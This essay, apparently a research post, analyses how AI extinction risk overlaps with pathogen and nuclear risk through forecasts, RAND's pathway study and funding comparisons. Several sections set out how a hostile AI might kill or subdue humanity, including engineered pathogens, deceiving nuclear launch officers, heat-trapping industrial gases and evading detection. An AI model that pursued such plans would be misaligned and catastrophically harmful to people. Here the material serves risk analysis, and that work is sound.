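| Metaculus, as of 2022 | Loss of over 95% of humanity through an AI failure by 2100 | 1.9% | Probably not |
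| Tournament superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 survivors because of AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Probably, if the AI's help was essential |
| Surveyed AI researchers | Extinction or permanent loss of power because of AI advances | 5% | Probably, if the AI's help was essential |

Hadshar compares several of these figures with the tournament's and notes that their definitions and dates differ. The narrowest definitions don't have the lowest figures. Ord's figure excludes misuse but is still 26 times as high as the superforecasters', so the gap must come mainly from their different views about AI.

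In everyday debate, people usually give a single number called p(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term became widely known in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic drew attention to it, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists earlier estimates, including 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hinton called such numbers a "gut feeling".

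p(doom) usually covers both people who turn AI into a weapon and people who lose control of it, so the pathogen case belongs in it. A biologist's estimate for engineered pandemics would include the same case. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has said that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, which is a clear comparison only if no AI starts the holocaust.

People also disagree about which outcomes count as doom. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to separate these. Let E be a permanent existential outcome and C a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation that comes about through AI. Then:

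P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E without C)

The second part includes a gradual, permanent loss of human power. This could happen without anyone dying, so it doesn't require a virus or warhead and can't be classed as the risk of a weapon. If someone's p(doom) is 20%, nearly all of it might be this kind of risk, or almost none. AI risk and weapon risk can overlap in the first part.

The definition Rosenberg and colleagues used in 2023 leaves out most of that second part. They asked 22 people who disagreed about AI how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI that took power but left a large, prosperous population alive wouldn't count. One of the more worried participants lowered their forecast partly because they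 came to think a takeover of this kind was more likely. The final median forecast was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical group.

In a separate survey about the next thousand years, Rosenberg and colleagues worded the possible outcomes so that they couldn't overlap. They listed extinction that an AI causes intentionally, extinction that it causes unintentionally and extinction through misuse as separate outcomes. This prevents double counting within AI risk, but an event can still be counted twice if the survey's forecasts are combined with the tournament's. A terrorist's AI-designed virus, for example, would be misuse in the survey and an engineered pathogen in the tournament.

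Kauk also set a rule for overlap when he put the researchers' survey question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%. He then had each model choose exactly one primary cause from loss of control, competitive pressure, failures within organisations and malicious use. The instructions classed AI-assisted bioterrorism as malicious use. The models chose loss of control in 88% of answers and competitive pressure in 10%, and almost never chose malicious use.

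The models may have given malicious use a substantial probability without choosing it. A model that assigned a 60% probability to loss of control as the cause, and 40% to malicious use, would choose loss of control every time. The options were also all causes that already count as AI risk, and none was a weapon, so pathogens could account for most of the 10% or none of it. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgements and thinks they probably echo published estimates.

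### An epidemic that either side could claim

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* deals with AI and pathogens together. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Such an epidemic would be thousands of times smaller than the catastrophes in the tournament, but it raises the same classification problem.

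The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants didn't expect that to happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the 1.5% estimate was therefore the more relevant one.

A biosecurity specialist could count the whole 1.5% as biological risk, because a pathogen causes all the deaths. An AI specialist could count as AI risk the 1.2 points that the AI's ability adds, which is 80% of the total. If we classified by agent, none of it would be AI risk, since the question was about epidemics that people cause. All three classifications are consistent with the forecast, but adding the first two figures would count the 1.2 points twice and give a total of 2.7%.

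The study's results on safeguards are just as hard to divide. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against tricks that get round safety limits and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. The 0.85-point reduction is for both measures together, though AI companies would carry out one and DNA suppliers the other.

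## Does the AI need the weapon, or the weapon need the AI?

The calculations in the worked table are based on the assumption that an AI gives up when it can't get its weapon. If it would turn to another weapon instead, getting rid of pathogens would prevent fewer catastrophes than the table suggests, and the case for counting those catastrophes as AI risk would be stronger. The argument that an AI would switch weapons has four premises.

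1. The AI has a goal that people stand in the way of.
2. It is capable enough to kill or disable them by at least one pathway.
3. At least one other pathway would also work.
4. If people block the first pathway, the AI still has the time and freedom to use another.

If all four are true, an AI that lost one weapon would kill people another way, so the danger comes from the AI rather than the weapon.

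The first premise doesn't require an AI that hates anyone. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview about his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people so that they couldn't switch it off, and use their atoms to make more paperclips. He thinks most goals would end similarly if the AI were capable enough to achieve them fully. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that superhuman AI would kill everyone if people built it soon with anything like modern methods. He doesn't make this conditional on which weapons the AI could reach.

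The second and third premises depend on what intelligence can do. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2006) complained that people picture intelligence as a talent for chess or mathematics and conclude that it is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees". Early humans had no impressive claws or teeth, and nothing about them suggested they would one day build tanks. "We invented the battleground on which we defeated lions and wolves," he wrote. People who list the pathways to catastrophe might likewise leave out the one an AI would use.

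He sketched one route, in which an AI works out how proteins fold and uses simple protein machinery to build self-replicating machines. He guessed that this might take about a week for a mind running a million times faster than a human one. But he cared more about the general method, in which the AI would combine small abilities, much as a hacker combines minor flaws in a computer system to gain full control, and would try another path if one was closed.

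He also advised engineers to assume that an AI could do anything, because a design that is safe only while the AI lacks some power is a bad design. That assumption is a sensible safety margin for someone building an AI, but it isn't evidence that a real AI would have many working pathways.

*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes extinction mostly as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most likely outcome is that an AI uses up the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own and wipes out humanity in the process. People might then die because factories had replaced their farms, without any pathogen or warhead, and it would be hard to classify such a catastrophe by the means the AI used.

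The chapter "We'd Lose" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, according to the book's companion page, *Resources for Chapter 6*. A skeptical review in Lawfare lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed as one of three questions the book leaves open. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* relies less on superior intelligence, arguing that AIs no smarter than people could still win if they quickly came to rival humanity in numbers and resources.

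The fourth premise gets less attention, although a lot depends on it. Bostrom expects a superintelligent AI to foresee that people might switch it off and to take precautions, but a less capable AI might not manage this. It also matters when the AI finds out that a pathway is closed. If it knows beforehand that vaccines would defeat its virus, it can choose another method without revealing itself. If it finds out only after releasing the virus, people will look for whoever did it, and the AI may not get a second chance.

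People can switch weapons too. A terrorist group that failed to obtain a virus might try explosives or poison gas, but hardly any group could kill a tenth of humanity with even one weapon, let alone two. This is a reason to name human catastrophes after the weapon and AI catastrophes after the AI, as Bostrom's 2002 list tends to do, but it applies only if the AI is much more capable than the terrorists.

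### If only a few pathways work

The opposing view is that very few pathways would work, so each is a bottleneck. In one online debate, a sceptic about superintelligence put the overlap between AI risk and biological risk at nearly 100% in the near and medium term. The sceptic meant the share of AI risk that involves biology, which can differ from the share of biological risk that involves AI. In the worked table, the 3 points that AI and pathogens have in common are half of AI's 6 points but three-quarters of the 4 points for pathogens.

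The sceptic reached this figure by ruling out the alternatives. After studying molecular nanotechnology in some depth, the sceptic thought that, even if AI sped up the research, it was at least 60 years away, possibly more than a century, and perhaps impossible. An AI that wanted to kill everyone would be foolish to wait for it when biological weapons already exist.

Nuclear weapons seemed a poor choice as well, because only a few countries have enough of them and people have to launch them. Another participant suggested that an AI might persuade those people, imitate their commander with faked video, or hide a back door in the electronics of new warheads. The sceptic replied that a launch needs the cooperation of a head of state and the military, who might refuse an order that seemed insane, and that an AI controlling a warhead in its bunker could only blow up the bunker. The sceptic thought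 the most plausible route was to convince officers that an attack was already under way.

Someone who works on biological risk disagreed for two reasons. First, a disease might not be able to kill everyone while people were actively trying to stop it, and even if such a disease existed, near-human AI might be unable to find it. Second, a determined attacker with enormous resources could combine a disease with disinformation and attacks on fragile systems, so even completely solving biological risk probably wouldn't remove the danger. The biosecurity worker thought humanity would be vulnerable to a superintelligent AI in so many ways that closing one route would hardly matter.

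The two were partly talking about different AIs. The sceptic didn't expect AI to become vastly more intelligent than people, and asked which other attack would work better than releasing a pathogen and then hunting down the survivors. The biosecurity worker's answer depended mainly on AIs with practically unlimited resources. Someone could consistently believe that the AIs of the next few years would need a pathogen to cause extinction and that later ones would have many other options. But the two did disagree about near-term AI. If the biosecurity worker is right that biology is too hard for it, the pathogen pathway carries little extinction risk in the near term, so blocking it would prevent little.

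### RAND's test of three pathways

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study in May 2025 of particular ways AI might cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led it, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because they supposed humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

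They then tried to prove themselves wrong by working out how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. The collapse of civilisation didn't count unless everyone died.

The team considered three ways an AI might cause the use of nuclear weapons: a government might give it a part in launch decisions, it might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might break into the control systems. The team didn't expect any of these to lead to extinction, because even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. Targeting the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all farmland with radiation.

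Pathogens were more worrying. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be isolated communities, which the AI would have to find and infect or kill in some other way after most of the people who run power stations and data centres had died. According to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team couldn't tell whether this was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.

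The climate pathway came closest to overturning the hypothesis. Speeding up ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a "true extinction threat", although they were unsure what an AI would contribute.

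Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these pathways:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants or launch systems
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that present systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, Axios reports. To do so, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Physical access could become easier, though. In a separate paper, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It adds that existing security practices, properly applied, could reduce this risk.

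The extinction study gives some support to the bottleneck view. An AI that lost access to pathogens couldn't simply switch to nuclear weapons, because those would leave survivors. To use the industrial gases, it would have to run a huge chemical industry without anyone noticing.

Combining weapons complicates this. The team suggested that a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if the attacker also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. The AI's biological task would then be easier, but its plan would require both weapons. Blocking either weapon might stop the plan, unless the AI could find a replacement.

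The four requirements, however, favour classifying by agent. They all concern the AI and its position in the world, and they are the same for all three pathways. If an AI can't deceive people or survive without them, Vermeer's team would expect it to fail whichever weapon it chooses.

The first requirement is the most doubtful of the four. Neither Bostrom's paperclip maker nor the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe has extinction as its final objective. The paperclip maker might kill people as a step towards something else, and the other AI might kill them without caring whether they live. The RAND team's reasoning is sound for the pathways they studied, where reaching the last survivors takes a lot of deliberate work. It is less convincing for an AI that keeps expanding its factories until nobody has anywhere to grow food.

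### Pathways that nobody has thought of

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works to raise awareness of existential risks, criticised the RAND study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that the team had given no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate, and had in effect tried to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than themselves.

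It also objected that the team had looked at the wrong stage, because an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take power. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

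One commenter defended the study's limited scope, arguing that a rogue AI would still have only a limited set of tools, so critics should be able to name at least one strategy the team had missed. The commenter also pointed out that losing control doesn't make nuclear weapons better at killing everyone. The reply was that losing control makes killing in general much easier, because a ruler can order some people to kill others or have them build weapons under a false pretext.

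Rotterdam is a weak precedent, since the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and most of them could expect to survive the occupation. People who thought an AI meant to kill them all would have less reason to stop fighting. Still, nuclear weapons might help an AI take power even if, as the RAND team found, they can't cause extinction. If the AI took power first, the eventual cause of death could be almost anything, and naming the catastrophe after that cause would explain little about how humanity lost.

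The objection about unknown pathways was raised long before the study, in an online exchange where one person argued that judging AI by a list of possible attacks was like securing a computer by fixing each flaw as someone reports it. If Drexler had died before he thought of molecular nanotechnology, the list would have been missing an entry and nobody would have known. A chimpanzee that listed the ways humans might harm chimpanzees would have missed nearly all of them.

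An opponent replied that this reasoning could dismiss any evidence, and that someone could just as well insist that hostile aliens might be on their way, using methods nobody can detect. The first person answered that there are reasons to expect advanced AI, such as steady progress in computing, but no comparable reasons to expect aliens. The first person also accepted that if people examined many kinds of attack and found that greater intelligence helped with none of them, that would be evidence against the argument and a reason to worry less.

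This seems a fair way to treat studies like RAND's. Each pathway found not to work makes switching a little less likely, especially for AIs not much more capable than the researchers. Nobody can test the pathways that only a much more capable AI would think of, so the argument can't establish how many there are. There may also be defences that nobody has thought of.

### Whether grey goo needs an AI

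With grey goo, the weapon may need the AI rather than the reverse. One argument is that self-replicating machines could not overrun the world without a powerful AI inside them. But the instructions such a machine needs, in addition to the equipment to move and copy itself, could be very simple.

Suppose someone builds a machine that travels a kilometre west, makes a copy of itself and repeats. A cosmic ray then deletes the "k" from "km" in one machine's instructions. That machine's descendants copy themselves every metre, so they soon outnumber the others.

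Mistakes like this could do a lot of damage, but the machines would still be stupid, and people could collect and scrap them. The argument continues that to take the whole planet while people fought back, the machines would have to outsmart them. Machines that can outsmart humanity are an AI problem, and any method of controlling AI should work on them too.

The argument's weak point is its claim that a replicator has to be clever to win. A computer virus isn't clever, although its writer may be. Critics imagined a replicator that floats through the air like mould spores and lives on water and carbon dioxide. Without needing a computer, it might remove so much carbon dioxide from the atmosphere that the planet froze. They also noted that engineers could prevent accidental changes to a replicator's blueprint by adding checks that disable any altered machine. The person who proposed the argument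 eventually accepted that unintelligent replicators could cause a catastrophe, but still doubted that they could kill everyone.

Living things offer some evidence for that doubt. There are already millions of kinds of microscopic replicators, and none has come close to turning the world into copies of itself. If one had succeeded, nobody would be here to notice, but people might still expect to find signs of near misses. An organism that can live anywhere tends to do worse in each place than a specialist, and one that multiplies quickly runs out of food or attracts predators. But engineers may be able to get around these limits, because they can make large changes to a design while evolution has to work through small ones.

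Even a replicator with no intelligence of its own would have to be designed by something intelligent. If molecular nanotechnology would take ordinary research 60 years or more, powerful AI may well arrive first and do much of the research needed to develop it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that rapid AI-driven progress could bring, along with bioweapons, drone swarms and inventions nobody has yet anticipated.

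If replicators need an AI to guide or invent them, grey goo poses little risk apart from AI. Preventing powerful AI would then prevent nearly all grey goo disasters, at least for several decades. Preventing nanotechnology would still leave an AI with pathogens, nuclear weapons and whatever else it could devise. If an AI built and released replicators, they would therefore depend on the AI much more than it depended on them.

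The two kinds of dependence lead to different classifications when a person releases the machines. If the machines can win only by being intelligent, the disaster looks like AI risk no matter who released them. But if an AI only helped invent them, a person who released them on purpose would still be the one who decided to kill, as in the pathogen case. Forethought's list accordingly keeps destructive technologies separate from the risk of AI takeover.

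Nanotechnology may also be dangerous without grey goo. Phoenix and Treder (2008), in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, argue that the main danger of molecular manufacturing is that people will misuse its products, which might include sophisticated weapons. Yudkowsky also worried that enormously powerful computers built with nanotechnology would make AI easier to create but no easier to control. He wanted safe AI to come first because it could then help people deal with nanotechnology.

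Nuclear weapons depend on AI much less, because states built them decades before advanced AI and could use them without it. Pathogens are in between. They occur naturally, and people can already alter them, but AI may make the deadliest ones easier to design.

### Putting a number on switching

Suppose people block the pathway by which an AI would have caused a catastrophe. Let *s* be the probability that the AI causes one by another pathway instead. The AI must both try another pathway and succeed, so if there is a 90% chance that it tries and a 50% chance that the attempt works, *s* is 0.45.

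In the worked table, AIs cause 3 percentage points of risk with pathogens, and people cause 1 point. Removing the pathogen pathway therefore saves:

1% + 3% × (1 − *s*)

If AIs never switch, *s* is 0 and the saving is 4 points. If *s* is 0.8, AIs still cause 2.4 of their 3 points by other means, so the saving is 1.6 points. For nuclear weapons, the saving is 3% + 1% × (1 − *s*). Removing AI saves 6 points whatever *s* is. For simplicity, the table assumes that *s* is the same for both weapons and that people never switch.

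| Value of *s* | Saved by removing AI | Saved by removing pathogens | Saved by removing nuclear weapons | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The top row matches classifying by involvement and the bottom row classifying by agent. Some of the disagreement over which rule to use may therefore be a factual one about how easily an AI could switch weapons. Someone who thinks an AI could always find another weapon will see no point in attributing the 3 points to pathogens, because eliminating pathogens wouldn't prevent the catastrophe.

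Switching also changes the benefit of blocking two pathways at once. Suppose the AIs behind those 3 points would use pathogens first, with nuclear weapons as their only alternative, and *s* is 0.8. Blocking pathogens alone removes 0.6 of the 3 points. Blocking nuclear weapons alone removes none, because the AIs would have used pathogens anyway. Blocking both removes all 3. Adding the separate benefits would give only 0.6, which would undercount the benefit of blocking both rather than count it twice.

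Nobody has measured *s*, and its value surely depends on how capable the AI is. A system that can barely carry out one attack will seldom have a second option that works, while one far more capable than any human organisation might have dozens. An estimate of *s* for the next few years could therefore be much lower than one for the end of the century.

Studies like RAND's could narrow the range by testing more pathways, and by testing whether each would let an AI take power as well as whether it would kill everyone. They could also identify steps that several pathways share. If an AI needs human helpers or automated laboratories for nearly everything it might try, *s* could be high when people block one weapon but low when they block access to the laboratories.

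Experiments could help show whether an AI would try again. Researchers could give an AI agent a harmless goal in a simulated environment, block its first route, and record how often it looks for others, including ones it has been told not to use. They could vary whether it learns of the obstacle beforehand or only after a failed attempt, and whether that failure alerts its overseers. Persistence in such a test would not show that the agent could make a second weapon work, which is the harder part of *s* to estimate.

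## What difference does the label make to where money and effort go?

In principle, the label on a catastrophe shouldn't affect how anyone spends money. A project's value is the total risk it removes per dollar, which is the same whether the funding comes from an AI budget or a biosecurity budget. But people who compare whole problems before comparing projects have to decide which catastrophes each problem includes, so their estimates can depend on the label.

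Suppose a government pays for a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, and the system blocks half of all attempts to cause a catastrophe with a pathogen. In the worked table, people cause 1 point of risk with pathogens and AIs cause 3. Screening removes half of the first, which is 0.5 points. It also blocks the AIs behind another 1.5 points. If *s*, the probability that a blocked AI causes a catastrophe by another pathway, is 0.8, only a fifth of that risk goes away. The gain is:

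0.5 + 1.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.8 points

A funder who classified by agent would count only the human attacks as pathogen risk and credit screening with half of 1 point, or 0.5. A funder who classified by means would also count the AI attacks that use pathogens and credit screening with half of 4 points, or 2.0. The first figure is too low because it leaves out AI attacks that screening would prevent, and the second is too high because most of the blocked AIs would find another weapon.

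These errors matter when another project competes for the money. Suppose that, for the same price, the government could improve the hotlines between nuclear powers, which would prevent some of the wars that people start without AI. A funder would value this project the same under either rule. If the hotlines remove 0.6 points, screening is the better buy, but a funder who classified by agent would choose the hotlines. If they remove 1.5 points, the hotlines are the better buy, but a funder who classified by means would choose screening.

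Even correct estimates can lead to a bad decision when two offices control the money. A foundation's biosecurity office might count only the 0.5 points from human attacks, and its AI office only the 0.3 from AIs. If each office requires at least 0.6 points for this price, both will turn down a project worth 0.8. The opposite mistake is for each office to claim every blocked attack that involves its category. The biosecurity office would then report 2.0 points and the AI office 1.5, and the foundation would think it had removed 3.5.

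### Who pays for what

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has separate funds for AI and biosecurity, and it defines the biosecurity fund largely by the type of weapon. The funder's *Request for Proposals* (2026) invited projects that would make it harder for "terrorists, states, or AI agents" to acquire powerful biological weapons. The biosecurity team would therefore cover both a murderer who has an AI design a virus and an AI that makes a virus for its own ends.

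The team is willing to fund work on AI models themselves. Its examples include software that detects when a user is seeking help with a weapon, and an organisation that would regularly try to get round AI companies' safeguards. It also wants to fund masks and air filters, which would protect people from a virus regardless of who released it.

So the label hasn't kept money away from the overlap, but the two budgets are very different in size. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals:

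| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

Some of the biosecurity money goes to preventing the misuse of AI, so these columns don't show how the funder thinks AI risk compares with biological risk. One person leads both programmes, which should make it easier to notice a project that falls between them. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time limits it more than money does. For a project that fits both programmes, the label may matter most by determining who reviews it and whether that person has time to.

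Coefficient Giving has no comparable fund for nuclear weapons. A third fund, *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, supports work outside the other two, but it also concentrates on advanced AI and bioengineering. An AI that set out to start a nuclear war would naturally concern the AI team, but it is less clear who would fund work to give leaders more time to decide in a nuclear crisis.

Giving What We Can's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* describes a fund, run by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, that covers war between great powers, nuclear war, AI and biological risks together, so its managers can support a project without first deciding which of these it belongs to. Founders Pledge lists a grant of about $2.5 million to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in January 2024, for a project called "Averting Armageddon", and $200,000 for nuclear dialogues between the United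 States and China. The fund's managers recommended these grants, but outside donors paid for them. Both are much smaller than the $160 million that Coefficient Giving recently approved for a single organisation working on AI alignment.

Different organizations can also put the same measure under different labels. Coefficient Giving funds DNA screening as biosecurity. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* (2026), a guide for policymakers, founders and funders, is part of a collection of projects meant to prepare the world for advanced AI. A donor who cares only about AI might learn about DNA screening there without ever reading a biosecurity proposal.

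### One virus, two places on a list

80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, lists seven core problems in order. Power-seeking AI comes first and extreme concentration of power second, followed by engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. Catastrophic AI misuse comes last on a separate list of six emerging priorities.

The pathogen case fits two of these entries. One is engineered pandemics, the third core problem. The other is AI misuse, where 80,000 Hours names bioweapons as the new technology that concerns it most and recommends DNA screening as one remedy. Depending on which entry they read, someone who wants to prevent such an attack could conclude that the problem is among the world's most pressing or that it is still speculative.

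Until 2025, 80,000 Hours' list of the world's most pressing problems had a single entry for risks from AI, which was mainly about AI with goals of its own. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that other dangers had become apparent as AI advanced, so the organisation gave several of them their own entries. It also merged the entry on nuclear weapons into the one on great power conflict, because nuclear risks are a major part of the worst wars it can imagine. That replaced an entry named after a weapon with one named after the parties who might use it. A nuclear war that results from two states racing to build the strongest AI fits the new entry well, but a launch that an AI brings about by deceiving officers doesn't, since the states may have had no quarrel.

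How much the boundaries between problems matter depends on how an adviser scores problems. 80,000 Hours compares them by how large, how neglected and how easy to solve they are. In an older account of its method, it defined ease of solving as the percentage of a problem that would be solved by doubling the resources devoted to it.

Suppose doubling the biosecurity budget would pay for the screening system. If the pandemic problem includes AI attacks, its scale is 4 points and screening solves 0.8 of them, or 20%. If it includes only human attacks, its scale is 1 point and screening solves half of it. Multiplying scale by percentage gives 0.8 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The gap becomes much larger, 2.0 against 0.5, if someone estimates 50% by thinking about human terrorists and then mistakenly applies it to the 4-point problem.

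The label also affects how neglected a risk looks. 80,000 Hours estimates that $1 billion to $2 billion a year is spent on preventing engineered pandemics, and that fewer than 10,000 people work to reduce risks from AI. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 of those people work on alignment and control, and that many other AI risks have only tens of people each. AI-made bioweapons will look badly neglected to someone who counts only the people working on AI misuse, and less so to someone who also counts the vaccine researchers and DNA screeners whose work would help.

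The label also affects research. Since April 2025, 80,000 Hours has focused on the transition to very capable AI and no longer actively investigates unrelated issues. It expects its views on other problems to go out of date. It still ranks bioweapons highly, partly because they might interact with AI. Someone who wants the organisation to look again at a danger now has a reason to describe it as an AI danger, even if another description would be more useful.

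### The case for funding catastrophes without loss of control

In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI (Schukraft, 2023). One team argued that the funder was concentrating too much on AI that escapes human control. It estimated a 5.7% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe through loss of control, and a 6.0% chance of one in which people still controlled the AI. Both figures assume that by 2070 someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all economically valuable mental work as well as a professional.

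The team started with Metaculus forecasts of a 38% chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be responsible if one happened. Multiplying them gives about 17%. The team then divided by 65%, its estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070, to get 26%.

To split the 26%, the team built a tree of scenarios from four questions: how fiercely developers compete, how fast AI improves, whether one AI or several come to dominate, and whether AI does what its operators want. For each branch, it guessed how many catastrophes would involve loss of control and how many of each kind would be permanent. The two final figures were close because loss of control accounted for only 35% of the catastrophes, but nearly two-thirds of those were permanent, compared with about a third of the rest.

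In the essay, the team classified mixed cases roughly by agent. They counted a nuclear war as loss of control if a misaligned AI caused it by spreading false information. The other category included pandemics and nuclear wars that AI made more likely while people remained in charge. The team recommended more work on both categories, such as tighter rules for AI in risky biological research and an end to policies of launching missiles on warning of an attack.

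There are two problems with basing that advice on the 6.0%. First, the category also included permanent totalitarian rule and the gradual loss of human values under competition, which tighter laboratory rules and slower missile launches would do little to prevent. Second, the Metaculus question asked about an AI "failure-mode". If forecasters took that to mean an AI going wrong, they would have left out most cases of people using a working AI to kill. The team would then have been dividing up a figure that left out much of what it wanted to measure, and should have added misuse on top of the 26%.

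The team acknowledged that it used single best guesses instead of ranges, had little time to test its main claims, and didn't know how the Metaculus forecasters had reached their estimates. It later thought it should have interviewed some researchers instead of relying so heavily on published work. A difference of 0.3 points between two such estimates isn't meaningful, but the broader claim that neither kind is negligible could still be right.

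A commenter who knew the biosecurity field replied that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme was already doing much of this. The team had searched the funder's grants database and found nothing. The commenter explained that the money went to people and groups who worked on biological risk in general, including its overlap with AI, so people looking for the work missed it because of how it was labelled. The commenter also doubted that an AI-made pandemic would need special defences, since early detection, quarantine and quick vaccines help against any outbreak.

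Coefficient Giving's announcement of its call for proposals has since named both human misuse of AI and harmful use of biotechnology by AI systems among its concerns (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Its biosecurity grants have also grown at least fivefold since 2024. These changes don't show that the essay persuaded anyone. The team's starting figure, Metaculus's estimate of AI's share of catastrophes, had fallen to 25% by June 2026. If everything else in the calculation stayed the same, the two results would fall to about 3.2% and 3.4%.

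### How forecasters divided the money

The 2022 tournament offers a rare chance to compare what people thought likely with what they would pay to prevent. As Hadshar describes, surveys before and after the tournament asked participants to divide three things between the risks:

- an extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risk
- the time of 100 new researchers who could work in many fields
- $50 billion for avoiding catastrophic risk, in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on it.

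Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share in every case but one, even though the superforecasters had rated a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one. The exception came after the tournament, when the superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest.

Hadshar suggests this was because participants thought AI was underfunded. In that case, an extra $10,000 might do more good in AI, even if nuclear risk deserved more money overall. The $50 billion question removes that advantage by starting every risk with no funding, and AI received its smallest percentage on that question.

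The wording may have mattered too. The $10,000 was for existential risk, and the superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The $50 billion was for catastrophic risk, and they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe. Both explanations predict the same pattern, so the results can't distinguish between them.

Participants divided money between overlapping topics. Someone worried about AI-designed viruses could have put money under AI, hoping to fund safer models, or under biological risks, hoping to fund DNA screening. A large share for AI therefore doesn't show that participants would have preferred alignment research to screening.

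### Whether to hurry

The label matters most in the argument over how fast to build advanced AI. Some people think humanity needs superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to protect it from everything else. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that delay allows more time to make AI safe but leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that a safe superintelligence could end, such as synthetic biology. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk if AI risk is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and to raise it if AI risk is relatively low.

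In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, nearly all of whom will die within decades without great advances in medicine. On many of his assumptions, they should accept even a high chance of catastrophe, moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. This argument depends heavily on deaths from ordinary ageing and disease, so relabelling a few percentage points of AI risk as pandemic risk, or the reverse, would affect it less than it would affect arguments based on extinction alone.

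*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) responds to the claim that people should develop AI quickly to escape a deadly pandemic. It describes a hypothetical scientist who wants to kill everyone with a pathogen but can't, because nobody in 2026 knows enough biology. If AI produces a century of progress in ten years, the scientist might succeed by 2036, even if every AI refuses to help. Governments would also have much less time to notice the danger and respond.

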